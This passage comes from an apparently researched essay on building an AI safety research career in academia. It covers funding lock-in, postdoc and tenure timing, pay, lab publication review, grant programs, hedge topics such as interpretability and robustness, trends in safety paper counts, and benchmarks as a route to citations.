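If assistantships tie students to topics, students with fellowships should choose more freely, and many say they do. In a survey reported in *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021), one winner of the NSF fellowship described it as "key in allowing me to choose my own research directions", and another said it made higher-risk research possible. The paper also includes an attempt to measure the fellowship's effects.

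The researchers followed 3,678 people who either won the fellowship between 1995 and 2005 or received an honorable mention, which carries prestige but no money. They matched winners with runners-up from similar backgrounds who studied the same field at similar institutions. The runners-up mostly relied on assistantships, so the study comes fairly close to comparing fellowships with assistantships.

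Winning raised the chance of finishing the PhD by 2.5 percentage points and the chance of starting in a postdoc by 5.7 points, but had no clear effect on getting a tenure-track job. It also raised output by an estimated 0.029 papers per student, about a tenth of the group's average of 0.26, when each paper is divided by its number of authors.

Fellowship winners were 4.2 percentage points more likely than runners-up to publish with their advisors, and the share of their papers written with advisors was about the same. This could mean that advisors joined projects the students had chosen, or that students who were completely free to choose mostly picked their advisors' subjects. The study didn't measure topics, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. The same data could be used to test whether winners' papers were less similar to their advisors' earlier work than the papers of runners-up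 were.

A fellowship's effect on a student's choice of topic seems to depend on when the student wins it. *Agentic Actions and Agentic Perspectives Among Fellowship-Funded Engineering Doctoral Students* (2025) draws on 2019 interviews with 23 students at one US university. Students who started the PhD with several years of outside funding felt they had a wider choice of advisors and projects. Those who won a fellowship in their second year or later mostly carried on with what they were already doing. One said it had made "really no difference" to the direction of their projects. Presumably, their advisor and accumulated work kept them where they were by then.

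Two students used their fellowships to leave their advisors. One advisor demanded that the student give up the money, and the student refused. A third student could take a summer internship that the advisor disliked, because the advisor wasn't paying the student.

Students who don't depend on an advisor's money can also get less of the advisor's attention. One student felt that the advisor's attitude was "I don't have to pay for you", and spent much of the fellowship on projects that came to nothing, until a second advisor stepped in during the fourth year. Another preferred working on a grant-funded project because the grant's deadlines kept a disorganized advisor on track. A student attempting a hard safety problem on a fellowship might be especially likely to be neglected, since the advisor would have no grant deadline to meet and little expertise to offer.

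Only 23 people were interviewed, 19 of them women, and none of the four departments was computer science. The interviews give examples of what can happen with a fellowship, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

### Lock-in on the safety side

A grant for safety research can also limit a student's choice of topic. Suppose a professor wins three years of funding to study mechanistic interpretability and hires a student who cares about AI risk. After a year, the student concludes that monitoring AI agents would do more good. The professor still owes the funder results on interpretability, and the student's pay depends on producing them.

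Such a change of mind is quite likely in a field that moves this fast. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", and blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Transformer also reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work on the subject. A student halfway through a funded thesis can't change topics as easily as a company can reassign its researchers. If Hendrycks is right, safety funding could keep students from more useful work, much as a robustness grant could.

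A safety-minded student may still prefer this kind of lock-in, because being tied to the second-best safety problem is usually better for them than being tied to one unrelated to safety. The student also gets an advisor and colleagues who know the field, which may help with a later move.

### Ways round the problem

The simplest way for a student to work on safety without the advisor's grant is to do it as a side project. A student who spends one day a week on it over 48 months of research does the equivalent of 9.6 months of full-time work, which is enough for a benchmark and perhaps a short interpretability study. But a benchmark that needs six months of full-time work would take two and a half years at that pace, and by then the models it was designed to test would be out of date. The deception analysis is better suited to slow progress, since it needs no computing and doesn't depend on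 particular models. An advisor who needs results for a report may object to either project.

A co-advisor can supervise the student's safety work while the first advisor continues to provide most of the funding, and can also write another recommendation letter. Xing and colleagues found that working with a mentor's other collaborators was associated with higher later impact, while writing too many papers with the mentor alone was associated with lower impact. Two advisors can make incompatible demands, but students can reduce this risk by getting them to agree early on which papers will go into the thesis and who will pay if the first advisor's grant runs out.

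A student can also change advisor, which is easiest in the first two years, before the thesis has taken shape. Some departments offer rotations, in which new students try out several research groups before choosing one. Others admit students on teaching pay without assigning them to a project. A student who switches later may have to teach for a term or two while looking for a professor with funding, and may lose the old advisor's goodwill and recommendation letter. The National Academies list changes in either person's research focus among the common causes of conflict between students and advisors.

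Professors can prevent some of these problems when they write the proposal. Promising to "improve the accuracy of image classifiers under tampering" commits a student to a narrow set of experiments, while promising to "understand and reduce unsafe behavior in trained models" would cover jailbreaks, interpretability and quite possibly a theory of deception. Reviewers may find the broader promise vague, so the professor would need to describe a few specific experiments and leave room for others. This is more practical with an NSF grant than with a defense contract because NSF is relatively flexible.

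Applicants can't change an existing grant, but they can ask about it before accepting an offer. An offer of three or four years' support may combine several sources, and the professor should be able to say which grant would pay the student, when it ends and what work the professor has promised the funder.

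## Postdocs and new professors

PhD graduates who want to become professors increasingly do a postdoc first. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15% of new assistant professors (the first rank on the tenure track) in 2018 had done one, compared with 33% in 2024. In 2025 the share was 38%, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. Another 34% came from other universities and 17% came straight from a PhD.

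A postdoc gives a researcher less extra time to publish than its length suggests. Departments typically want applications in December for professorships that start the next autumn. NeurIPS takes submissions in May and announces decisions in September. The table shows how these dates affect someone who starts a postdoc in September 2026 and wants a professorship when it ends.

| Length of postdoc | Job applications due | Last NeurIPS deadline with a decision in time | Months of work before that deadline |
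|---|---|---|---|
| One year | December 2026 | May 2026 | None |
| Two years | December 2027 | May 2027 | 8 |
| Three years | December 2028 | May 2028 | 20 |

A postdoc on a one-year contract applies for their next job almost entirely on the strength of their PhD work. A two-year contract leaves time to finish a six-month jailbreak benchmark before applying, but not a twelve-month interpretability study, unless the researcher began it as a student. Supervisors also often pay postdocs from grants, and have promised the funders certain results.

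Departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors in 2025 and hired 303. When they explained why faculty posts of any rank stayed empty, 46% said candidates turned down their offers and 21% said they couldn't find a suitable person. The strongest candidates evidently have a choice of jobs, but there are far fewer posts than new PhDs.

Professorships specifically for safety research are hard to find. The University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence (Tenure Track)* (2025) asked for expertise in AI-driven cybersecurity or in "trustworthiness, explainability, or fairness". An interpretability researcher could reasonably apply under explainability, while someone who studies deceptive models would have to argue that their work counts as trustworthiness research. According to *AI Faculty Cluster Hire*, Washington University in St. Louis plans to recruit more than 30 professors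 over three years for AI research across science, society and creative work, rather than for safety specifically. Safety researchers can still get posts that aren't reserved for safety. Transformer describes Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, as an incoming professor at Boston University.

In early 2026, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley advertised an AI safety job for a researcher who would lead their own projects. The listing, *Assistant Research Scientist* (UC Berkeley, 2026), offered $124,200 to $156,000. But the job was for one year, and any extension depended on performance and continued funding.

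### What one department counts towards tenure

A new professor in the United States usually faces a tenure review in about the sixth year. Boston University's *Expectations for Successful Candidates for Tenure in Computer Science* (2022) describes what one department expects by then.

| Part of the record | What the department expects |
|---|---|
| Papers | Significant peer-reviewed work, including at top conferences, with citations and outside experts as further evidence |
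| Independence | Research clearly separate from former mentors' and well beyond the PhD and postdoc |
| Money | Leadership of at least one federally funded project |
| PhD students | Senior students who publish, present their work and are on track to finish |
| Software and data | Can count, particularly if outside evaluators value them and they accompany papers in leading venues |
| Reputation | National distinction; talks, awards and advisory posts help but don't substitute for papers |
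| Teaching and service | Accomplished teaching, and less service than the department expects after tenure |

The requirement for federal money may be the most awkward for a safety researcher, because federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment. A professor could raise $1 million from a safety foundation and still not meet the requirement. The obvious solution is a second line of work that a federal agency will support, such as robustness, but that takes time and some of the professor's students would have to work on it.

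The expectation about students gives new professors another reason to prefer lower-risk student projects. Boston University doesn't expect a new professor's students to have graduated by the review, because it puts the median PhD at six to seven years. But a student who joined in the professor's second year would be in their fourth or fifth year by then. If that student had spent all those years on a conceptual analysis without producing a paper, the professor's case would suffer too.

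### A blog post, a government test and a slow idea

Under Boston University's policy, a new professor's influential Alignment Forum post could at most support the case for tenure, because it hasn't gone through peer review. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs uses a more mechanical test. Its *CS RPT Criteria* (2025) counts a refereed paper as significant if it appears in one of the top 20 venues that Google Scholar lists for its subject, or in a venue with an h-index of at least 20, which means that at least 20 of the venue's papers have at least 20 citations each. A blog post can't qualify that way, however many people read it.

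Some academics would also be suspicious of a post because it appeared on the Alignment Forum. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, has written that some claims on LessWrong, the forum's parent site, lead established researchers to think that its users know little and are far too confident. If one of those researchers writes a letter for the tenure review, an admired post could hurt the professor's case. The professor can reduce the risk by turning the post into a paper. Amato and colleagues recognize that an early version of a paper may attract more citations than the reviewed one, and advise authors to link the two.

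A safety evaluation used by a government is harder to classify, because it could count as research, software or service. For example, the professor might build a test of whether a model can break into computer networks, which the UK's AI Security Institute then adopts. Amato and colleagues treat advising governments as service, which counts for less than research at Boston University. They say committees can judge software by its users and downloads, but warn that a popular program may involve no significant intellectual contribution. American University's *Computer Science TPR Guidelines Tenure Line* (2023) is more favorable to software, stating that software and computer chips can transmit ideas as publications do.

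The test would count most if a published paper explained why earlier tests missed something important. If the government kept the whole test secret, outside experts would have little to assess. The professor could publish the method and some harmless examples while withholding questions that might help an attacker.

A slow conceptual project has a better chance in principle. Friedman and Schneider's *Incentivizing Quality and Impact* recommended in 2015 that departments emphasize a small number of high-quality papers or artifacts. The 2025 guidance makes the same recommendation and suggests sending outside experts a few representative works so that they have less reason to count papers. Boston University also does not treat quantity as a measure of significance, but adds that researchers often build significance through "sustained productivity".

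Timing is still a problem, because if a professor spends four years on a theory of deception and another year getting it published, the paper comes out just before the tenure review. The outside experts must then judge it without knowing whether anyone will build on it. They would have more evidence if the professor published the definitions in the second year and a first theorem in the fourth. These are inferences from written policies, since nobody appears to have compared the tenure decisions of safety researchers with those of other computer scientists.

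### Computing power, models and pay

Many people who could become professors could also work for a company. For *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (2020), Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot surveyed 254 people who had finished AI-related PhDs at top US programs between 2014 and 2018. Most said it was extremely important that a job let them pursue their research interests and offer good colleagues, interesting technical problems and room to grow. Access to computing power and data was among the least important factors. They found academia unattractive only for its pay, and rated large companies highest for pay and computing.

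Only 11% of those invited replied, and the survey ended in January 2020. Around then, a university could still train a language model on a handful of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing. By 2025, according to Transformer, a frontier model needed more than 100,000 of them, hundreds of millions of dollars and a team of expensive engineers. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety non-profit FAR.AI, says academic computer science "is not structured to support that". Respondents might well rank computing power higher if the survey were repeated today.

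A professor can study a frontier model without training one, but a commercial model's public interface doesn't provide the activations behind a refusal. Krueger says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, though some company employees report having little more access than academics do. Researchers can also work in government, where the UK AI Security Institute offers its staff priority access to leading models.

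The pay gap between academia and industry depends heavily on the company. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* gives median nine-month salaries in the United States for 2025 of $66,504 for postdocs and $128,000 for newly hired assistant professors. A new professor whose grants also cover three summer months at the same rate would earn about $171,000. Ngo (2026) reports in *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* that employers expected to pay new computer science PhDs an average of $121,667 that year. A professor may therefore earn as much as many graduates who go into industry. But the $350,000 minimum for Anthropic's Alignment Science team is about twice the professor's total and four times what the postdoc would earn over a full year at the same monthly rate.

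Few professors seem to leave for industry. Of the faculty departures that departments reported in 2025, 7.5% were to companies, while 77% were retirements or moves to other universities. Industry probably draws people away mostly before they become professors, while they are postdocs or choosing between offers, though the departments' figures don't show how many of the candidates who turned them down went to companies.

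Some researchers combine academic and industry work through joint appointments or a year's leave at a company. Amato and colleagues favor such arrangements because academics get better tools and larger datasets, but warn that a split job leaves less time for the work that earns tenure. They ask departments to adjust their expectations accordingly.

### Who can stop a paper

University researchers can normally publish without asking their employer's communications department, while Transformer reports that the frontier labs OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what staff could publish from around 2022, as they began turning their research into products. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, felt "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure but thinks this has probably changed.

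Another former OpenAI employee, who spoke anonymously for fear of professional retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. The employee said the process "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", since few people want to spend months on a result they expect the company to block. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

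If that is typical, counting blocked papers would understate the effect, because some researchers never start the projects. But the account comes from one or two people about one company, and the article includes no reply from OpenAI. Labs can have good reasons to review papers, since details of a new jailbreak could help attackers and a description of a training method could help a competitor. Labs also allow a lot of safety work to be published, including papers by most of Anthropic's fellows. The risk for a safety-minded researcher is probably greatest when a result would embarrass the company.

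### Grants for academics

A new professor with money for staff and computing can do some of the work that might otherwise require a job in industry. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, awarded £50,000 to £1 million per project in its first round. It covers alignment and AI control, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it tries to. Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply. The fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The grants totalled £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each.

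The fund pays for researchers' salaries, including the professor's own time on the project, and for cloud computing, equipment and travel. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, a university can add 20% of its labor costs for overheads without further paperwork. A professor who needs £140,000 to employ a postdoc for two years and £40,000 for computing could therefore request £208,000 in total. The guidance has no category for tuition fees or hiring someone to take over the professor's teaching. It also excludes training, on the grounds that teams should already have the skills they need.

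That last rule makes it harder for a professor to use the money to learn a new field, though the fund says it welcomes people who are just beginning to explore alignment. Reviewers consider the team's track record, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets applicants include preprints and products among their five most relevant outputs. A new professor best known for a software tool can therefore present it to these reviewers more easily than to some tenure committees.

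Alignment Project grants suit postdocs better than PhD students because they fund projects much shorter than a PhD. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months when the institute funds the project directly. Even a postdoc may be hard to hire in time, because the institute wanted work to begin within two weeks of signing the agreement. One applicant objected that this left no time to recruit anyone. The institute also normally pays monthly in arrears, so the university has to cover the first wages.

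The UK AI Security Institute had planned to open another round of *The Alignment Project* in summer 2026. By August, the institute said on the project's page that a similar program in 2026 was unlikely, but that it expected to offer other academic grants. Its *AISI Challenge Fund* had earlier offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to academics and non-profits in Britain and abroad.

Frontier labs also pay for some of this academic research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, which Anthropic also backs. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, which gives the companies some say over which outside projects go ahead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several labs founded, announced more than $5 million for 11 recipients in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One recipient was the California Institute of Technology, for work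 on detecting biological threats, but others were non-profits and companies.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, accepted proposals until May 17, 2026 for technical research on the risks of frontier AI. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* lists the call as open to faculty. The call's first aim is to explain why safety-trained models can still learn goals that fail in new situations or under pressure. The conceptual analysis of deception would fit that aim unusually well, especially if the professor proposed a way to test it.

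Coefficient Giving is the most flexible of these funders. Since January 2024 it has given more than $205 million to recipients working on transformative AI, including universities, non-profits and individuals, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, describes the funder's technical safety program as open to graduate students, professors and independent researchers. Applicants first send 300 words and hear back within two weeks. Those who then submit a full proposal get a decision about two months later. The grants range from quickly awarded credits for using commercial models to multi-year support for organizations. A postdoc with eight months before a conference deadline could realistically use the credits to finish a jailbreak benchmark.

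Coefficient Giving's staff also look for researchers to fund. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement in which fellows talk to potential grantees about important neglected work and help draft a future call for proposals. The funder may therefore have a topic in mind and contact a professor who has never applied for safety money. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) lists, for science faculty, a separate Coefficient Giving program for projects that help new people enter the field. This program could appeal to a professor who wants to train safety researchers as well as do safety research.

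## Topics that count both as safety and as mainstream machine learning

Safety jobs and grants may be scarce by the time a student graduates. A student can prepare for that by choosing a safety-adjacent topic, which some readers count as safety research and others as ordinary machine learning. The thesis is then relevant experience for a job on a lab's safety team, and if no such job is open, the same papers support an application to a university or a company with no interest in AI catastrophes.

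Four topics suit this kind of hedge. Interpretability could reveal that a model is hiding a goal, and it also helps engineers find out why a product fails. Adversarial robustness, or resistance to hostile inputs, protects chatbots against jailbreaks and spam filters against spammers. Uncertainty estimation makes a model's confidence match its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A hospital can then send scans the model is unsure about to a doctor, and an AI agent can ask before doing something its users might not want. Reward learning infers what people want from their choices. A developer can use it to train a model to follow instructions, or to predict which advertisements people will click on.

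Some safety researchers deliberately wrote for both safety and mainstream machine learning audiences. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks and three colleagues, presented research areas to academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). A later forum post by Hendrycks described many of the same areas as ways to reduce that risk. A student can similarly write up one set of experiments with a different introduction for each audience.

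### Interpretability, robustness and agent foundations

Some safety topics, such as agent foundations, don't work as a hedge. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) describes agent foundations as the theory of how intelligent agents should make decisions, including agents with limited computing power and agents that are part of the world they reason about. The conceptual analysis of deception described earlier is closely related.

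Conferences don't seem to report acceptance rates by safety topic, so the number of accepted papers has to serve as a rough guide to how easy each topic is to publish. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found 2,182 about safety. Of these, 761 were on interpretability, 549 on attacking language models or making them robust, and 37 on agent foundations. Part of the gap must come from the number of people working on each topic, so the counts don't show that reviewers reject theory papers more often.

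Employers also differ by topic. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering models, and over 100 on safeguards such as filters that block jailbreaks. These figures are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. The best available estimate for agent foundations dates from 2020, when Andrew Critch, who studies existential risk from AI, guessed that about half of the world's progress came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit with a fairly small staff. Most of the other work he singled out came from two university groups, at Duke and Cornell.

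*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* also scores research areas out of 10 for how much they would help prevent an existential catastrophe, though Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective". The list doesn't include adversarial robustness. The nearest entry is robustness to changed conditions, such as a self-driving car encountering snow for the first time.

| | Interpretability | Robustness of language models | Agent foundations |
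|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers, 2020–2025 | 761 | 549 | 37 |
| Likely employers | Frontier labs, universities, non-profits, startups | Frontier labs, universities, security companies, firms that run chatbots | A few non-profits and theory groups |
| Critch's 2020 score for reducing existential risk | 8 | 1, for robustness to changed conditions | 3 |

By these measures interpretability is the best hedge of the three, and Critch called it a "pretty robustly safe and valuable career move". But how directly a topic addresses the danger depends on which danger the student is worried about. Someone worried that criminals will use a model to make a biological weapon has good reason to study jailbreaks, regardless of how robustness in general scores. Someone worried about deceptive models might choose interpretability, although Arb Research lists several critics who doubt that it will reliably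 detect deception. Someone who thinks researchers don't yet understand what it means for a machine to have a goal may find both topics premature.

Critch gave agent foundations the highest score on the list for educational value, 8 out of 10, because its researchers question assumptions that others in safety take for granted. Students could therefore compromise by studying the theory and applying it to a topic that more people publish on. Those with unusual mathematical ability may not need to compromise. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* suggests theoretical alignment for people with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and a good theorem can also interest employers outside safety.

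### How the mix of safety papers changed

Silva and Oduro mainly argue that safety research ignores harm to Black people, but their data also show which safety topics grew. They collected the titles and abstracts of main-track papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 by ten conferences: four on machine learning (including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), three on language processing and three on AI ethics.

Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort the papers into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, keeping doubtful cases as safety or ethics. They then used a second model to examine the 3,172 safety candidates more carefully, assign each one a topic, and classify safety as a side note, one of the paper's equal goals or its main goal. They dropped the papers in which safety was a side note, which left 2,182. As a check, they ran a model from a different company on samples of the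 papers, and the two systems assigned the same group of topics 85% of the time.

Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from 34 to 1,282. The table lists the published shares and the paper counts calculated from them.

| Group of topics | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Papers | Share of safety papers, 2025 | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 56% | 19 | 33% | 417 |
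| Robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling | 18% | 6 | 60% | about 770 |
| Agent foundations | 18% | 6 | 1% | 8 |

Silva and Oduro warn that the shares are unstable in any year with fewer than 50 safety papers. In 2020, three more or three fewer papers on agent foundations would have moved its share by about 9 percentage points. Interpretability's share of safety papers fell even though the number of interpretability papers grew more than twentyfold. Agent foundations stayed at a handful of papers a year while the conferences almost tripled in size.

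Part of the shift comes from how safety was defined. Silva and Oduro counted robustness research as safety when it concerned language models or AI agents, but as reliability when it concerned narrow vision models. In 2020, much robustness research was about image classifiers. A student who worked on tampered images that year and on jailbreaks in 2025 would appear in the data to have moved into safety, even if their research question had not changed.

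*Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition of safety, which included robustness, uncertainty and explainability. Of the papers it classified as safety, 1,882 were also in Silva and Oduro's collection. Silva and Oduro's first model had classified only 27% of these as safety, with 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Someone who wrote one of those reliability papers could honestly describe it as safety research to one employer and as ordinary machine learning to another.

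Career hedging could explain some of the pattern. Students worried about jobs would avoid agent foundations and choose topics that many companies pay for, and the growth was in those topics. But hedging doesn't explain why interpretability, probably the best hedge, lost share to work on attacks and defenses.

The arrival of chat models explains that better. A jailbreak requires a model that refuses requests, and before late 2022 few people outside the labs had access to one. Once millions of people were using chat models, developers needed attacks, defenses and better training methods, and academics could test the models cheaply. Silva and Oduro attribute the shift to chat models, and the timing fits, since safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Agent foundations researchers may also publish in journals, workshops and online forums, which the data leave out. Both explanations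 could be true, and paper counts can't distinguish between them because they don't show what any student would have preferred to study.

### What can go wrong with a hedge

A project can drift towards whatever reviewers reward. A student might start by asking whether a model's activations reveal deception. Deception is hard to define, so the student switches to refusal, which is easy to measure. Reviewers then ask for a comparison with earlier methods, and the final paper presents a way to detect refusals 3% more accurately. Each step is reasonable, but readers learn little about deception from the result.

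The conference papers are consistent with this drift. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or controlling models that might be working against their developers. The true number is higher because the data exclude reports from labs and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Arb Research's review also covers forum posts, but Arb admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems researchers already know how to write a paper about.

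Another objection is that some of these topics mainly make AI more useful and so speed up its development. Critch gave both robustness to changed conditions and reward learning 1 out of 10 because companies need them to sell products and will pay for them anyway. On this view, progress in reward learning lets companies release powerful systems sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on rules. Arb Research estimated that by 2025 more than 500 people were working on the general approach of adjusting models by their outputs, mostly with industry funding, so one more PhD student adds very little.

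It is often hard to tell whether a project is safety or capabilities research. In a discussion under *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, one reader pointed out that training models on less data looks like ordinary capabilities research, but a model that needs few examples would also be easier to teach human values, since examples of those are slow to collect. Another reader cited research suggesting that a model's vulnerability to tampered inputs is closely tied to its ordinary error rate. If so, robustness research will always advance capabilities as well, because a student can't reduce the vulnerability without also reducing the error rate.

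Critch worries in that post that people will deceive themselves. Researchers who care about safety but work on something else feel pressure to say their work is "relevant to safety". A company or department full of such people looks as if it is dealing with the problem when nobody there is. Critch compares them to environmentalists who study the roots of one obscure tree and tell themselves they are working on climate change.

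Many students who hedge plan to do more important safety work later, and some never will. How much this matters depends on how many eventually move. Suppose a student with a thesis squarely on safety has a 50% chance of getting a safety job at graduation and otherwise leaves research. A student whose topic is less closely tied to safety has a 40% chance, but otherwise gets an ordinary machine learning job and may move into safety later. The second student is more likely to end up in safety if more than one in six of the people who take the ordinary job later move. If AI is advancing so fast that late movers have only half as many useful years left, more than one in three would have to move to make up for the lower chance at graduation. A comfortable salary and a new specialty could easily keep the share below that.

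### What carries over to safety work

Critch nevertheless advises new researchers to go to a good graduate school and learn first. Critch thinks it is fine if students' early papers contribute nothing to safety, as long as the papers teach them something they need to understand it and they don't pretend the papers contribute. Once students can make real contributions, Critch advises them to judge their projects by whether other people would find them useful. One reader objected that students who spend years mainly absorbing knowledge can become lost when they have to choose a problem that nobody has written about. Students who hedge avoid this if they do original research from the start, even on a second-choice problem.

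*How to do a PhD in AI safety*, by a PhD student in the field, argues that working on topics the research community cares about makes the community more willing to listen when the student turns to a neglected problem. The author warns, "Publishing good papers is not the problem, deluding yourself is." A student can guard against this by writing down a personal research agenda, including how each project would reduce the risk, and checking the next project against it. A student who can't connect a third robustness paper to the agenda has probably drifted from it.

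Skills from mainstream machine learning transfer to safety work. Someone who has trained image classifiers to resist tampering knows how to design an attack, choose a fair comparison and spot a defense that works only against weak attackers. All three skills are useful in research on jailbreaks, and many safety teams ask for this kind of engineering experience.

Mainstream methods have also proved useful for safety, as Bricken's work on sparse representations did at Anthropic. Labs now use classifiers, one of the oldest tools in machine learning, to check chatbot requests and answers for dangerous content. Reward learning is more disputed. It helps developers get chatbots to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but it also made chatbots popular products. A student who expects the worst harm from disobedient systems will probably count reward learning as a safety success, while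 one who fears a race to build more powerful systems may not.

These examples are successes picked in hindsight. For each mainstream method that helped safety, there may be dozens that didn't, so the examples show that a safety-adjacent thesis can help safety, but not how often it does.

### The cost of changing field

In 2020, a student who hoped to move into AI safety eventually was about to start a PhD on simulating crowds with many AI agents. The student asked in *How to choose a PhD with AI safety in mind* whether starting in a loosely related area would make the move harder.

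A large study of research careers found a "pivot penalty", in which the further researchers move from their past work, the less impact their new work has. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee's report on the study, praises its data and broad applicability but raises doubts. The study measured distance by journals, not fields, and included little discussion of the benefits of moving. Other explanations, such as the timing of rewards or changes in what journals want to publish, might account for part of the penalty. People may also change subject because their old work was going badly, in which case the move itself didn't cause the lower impact.

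The penalty probably matters less to a PhD student, who has less work to abandon than a professor. A student who cares about safety could also reasonably accept it, even if, say, their first papers on monitoring AI agents would get only 40 citations each and their papers on crowd simulation would get 100. But hiring committees look at citations, and the drop would come just when the student needs to show that they can succeed in the new field.

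How closely a topic chosen as a career hedge relates to the student's eventual goal therefore matters a great deal. A student who works on tampered images can switch to jailbreaks fairly easily. Switching from crowd simulation to reward learning is harder, though studying how agents in a crowd learn what people want could help. Someone who hopes to work on agent foundations but chooses image robustness for its job prospects may have to start almost from the beginning.

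### Has the hedge reversed?

Safety papers grew from one in 200 accepted papers in 2020 to about one in 16 in 2025. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which used language models to group more than 100,000 AI conference papers by subject, lists "safety and controllability" among the themes now driving the field. Departments have also become more interested in safety, and safety funders offer money that federal agencies may not. Working on topics that count as both is usually described as a hedge, with safety as the risky part and mainstream machine learning as the secure part, but that description is less plausible than it was in 2020. A student with no particular concern about AI risk now has a reason to call their work safety research.

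Relabeling can take very little effort. A student who makes image classifiers more accurate in bad weather can add a sentence about safe deployment to the abstract and apply for a safety grant, without changing any experiments. Silva and Oduro kept general reliability improvements out of their safety class partly because of this problem, citing a 2024 paper in which Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing".

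Among the accepted papers that Silva and Oduro's first model flagged as safety, the share in which safety was a side note fell between 2020 and 2025. It should have risen if authors were merely adding a sentence about safety to ordinary papers. In every year, the share of accepted papers flagged by the first model was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the share that survived the second reading. In 2020, only 0.5% of accepted papers survived, which implies that at most about a quarter of the flagged papers had safety as a real goal. In 2025, 6.4% survived, and the proportion was nearly 80%. Silva and Oduro conclude that safety research became more committed as it grew.

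Both models read only titles and abstracts, which are the parts an author would rewrite to make a paper look like safety research. An author who did this skillfully would present safety as the main goal, and the models would count the paper as committed to safety. The result is therefore evidence against careless relabeling but provides little evidence about skillful relabeling. A better test would follow individual authors over time and check whether their methods, data and experiments changed when the word "safety" entered their abstracts.

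Even if relabeling is common, it isn't always harmful. A student who enters interpretability because it is fashionable may still make a discovery that safety researchers need, and may come to care about the risks. Relabeling does more harm when it attracts money to work that companies would have paid for anyway, or when it makes a neglected problem look well staffed.

The popularity of the safety label makes a student's safety thesis less risky outside the field, but it also attracts competitors, and a large number of safety papers doesn't mean there are enough safety jobs for the people who write them. In 2020 Critch scored interpretability 6 out of 10 for neglect and expected the score to fall to 2 by 2030. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* advises students to avoid crowded areas, which by now could include the most popular topics that count as both safety and mainstream machine learning.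 Few people working on those topics are likely to move on to agent foundations, where one good paper would have made up an eighth of the 2025 total.

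## Benchmarks and datasets as a route to citations

A benchmark is a shared test that researchers use to score models. A jailbreak benchmark is fairly easy to publish and can collect citations for years, because anyone who later reports a score on it normally cites the paper that introduced it. Papers on competing jailbreak defenses can all cite the same benchmark, while a paper on a new defense is cited mainly by people who build on that defense or compare their own with it. Citations matter most to students who want to become professors, because hiring and tenure committees look at them.

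Reviewers add to the demand for benchmarks. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung wrote that record results on a handful of popular datasets helped authors get papers accepted. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, five of them PhD students, about leaderboards, which rank language models by benchmark scores or users' votes. All three who worked on language processing said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best current models. Such comparisons require a test that other authors have also used. The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt no such pressure.

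All eight distrusted the rankings, and seven knew that companies can tune models to do well on a fixed test. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight still used rankings as a rough guide. That seems too strong, since five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and seven chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations. The interviews also covered general leaderboards, not safety ones. Still, the language researchers' answers suggest that a benchmark can keep being cited by people who doubt it, as long as reviewers want the comparison.

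### Building a benchmark without a lab's computers

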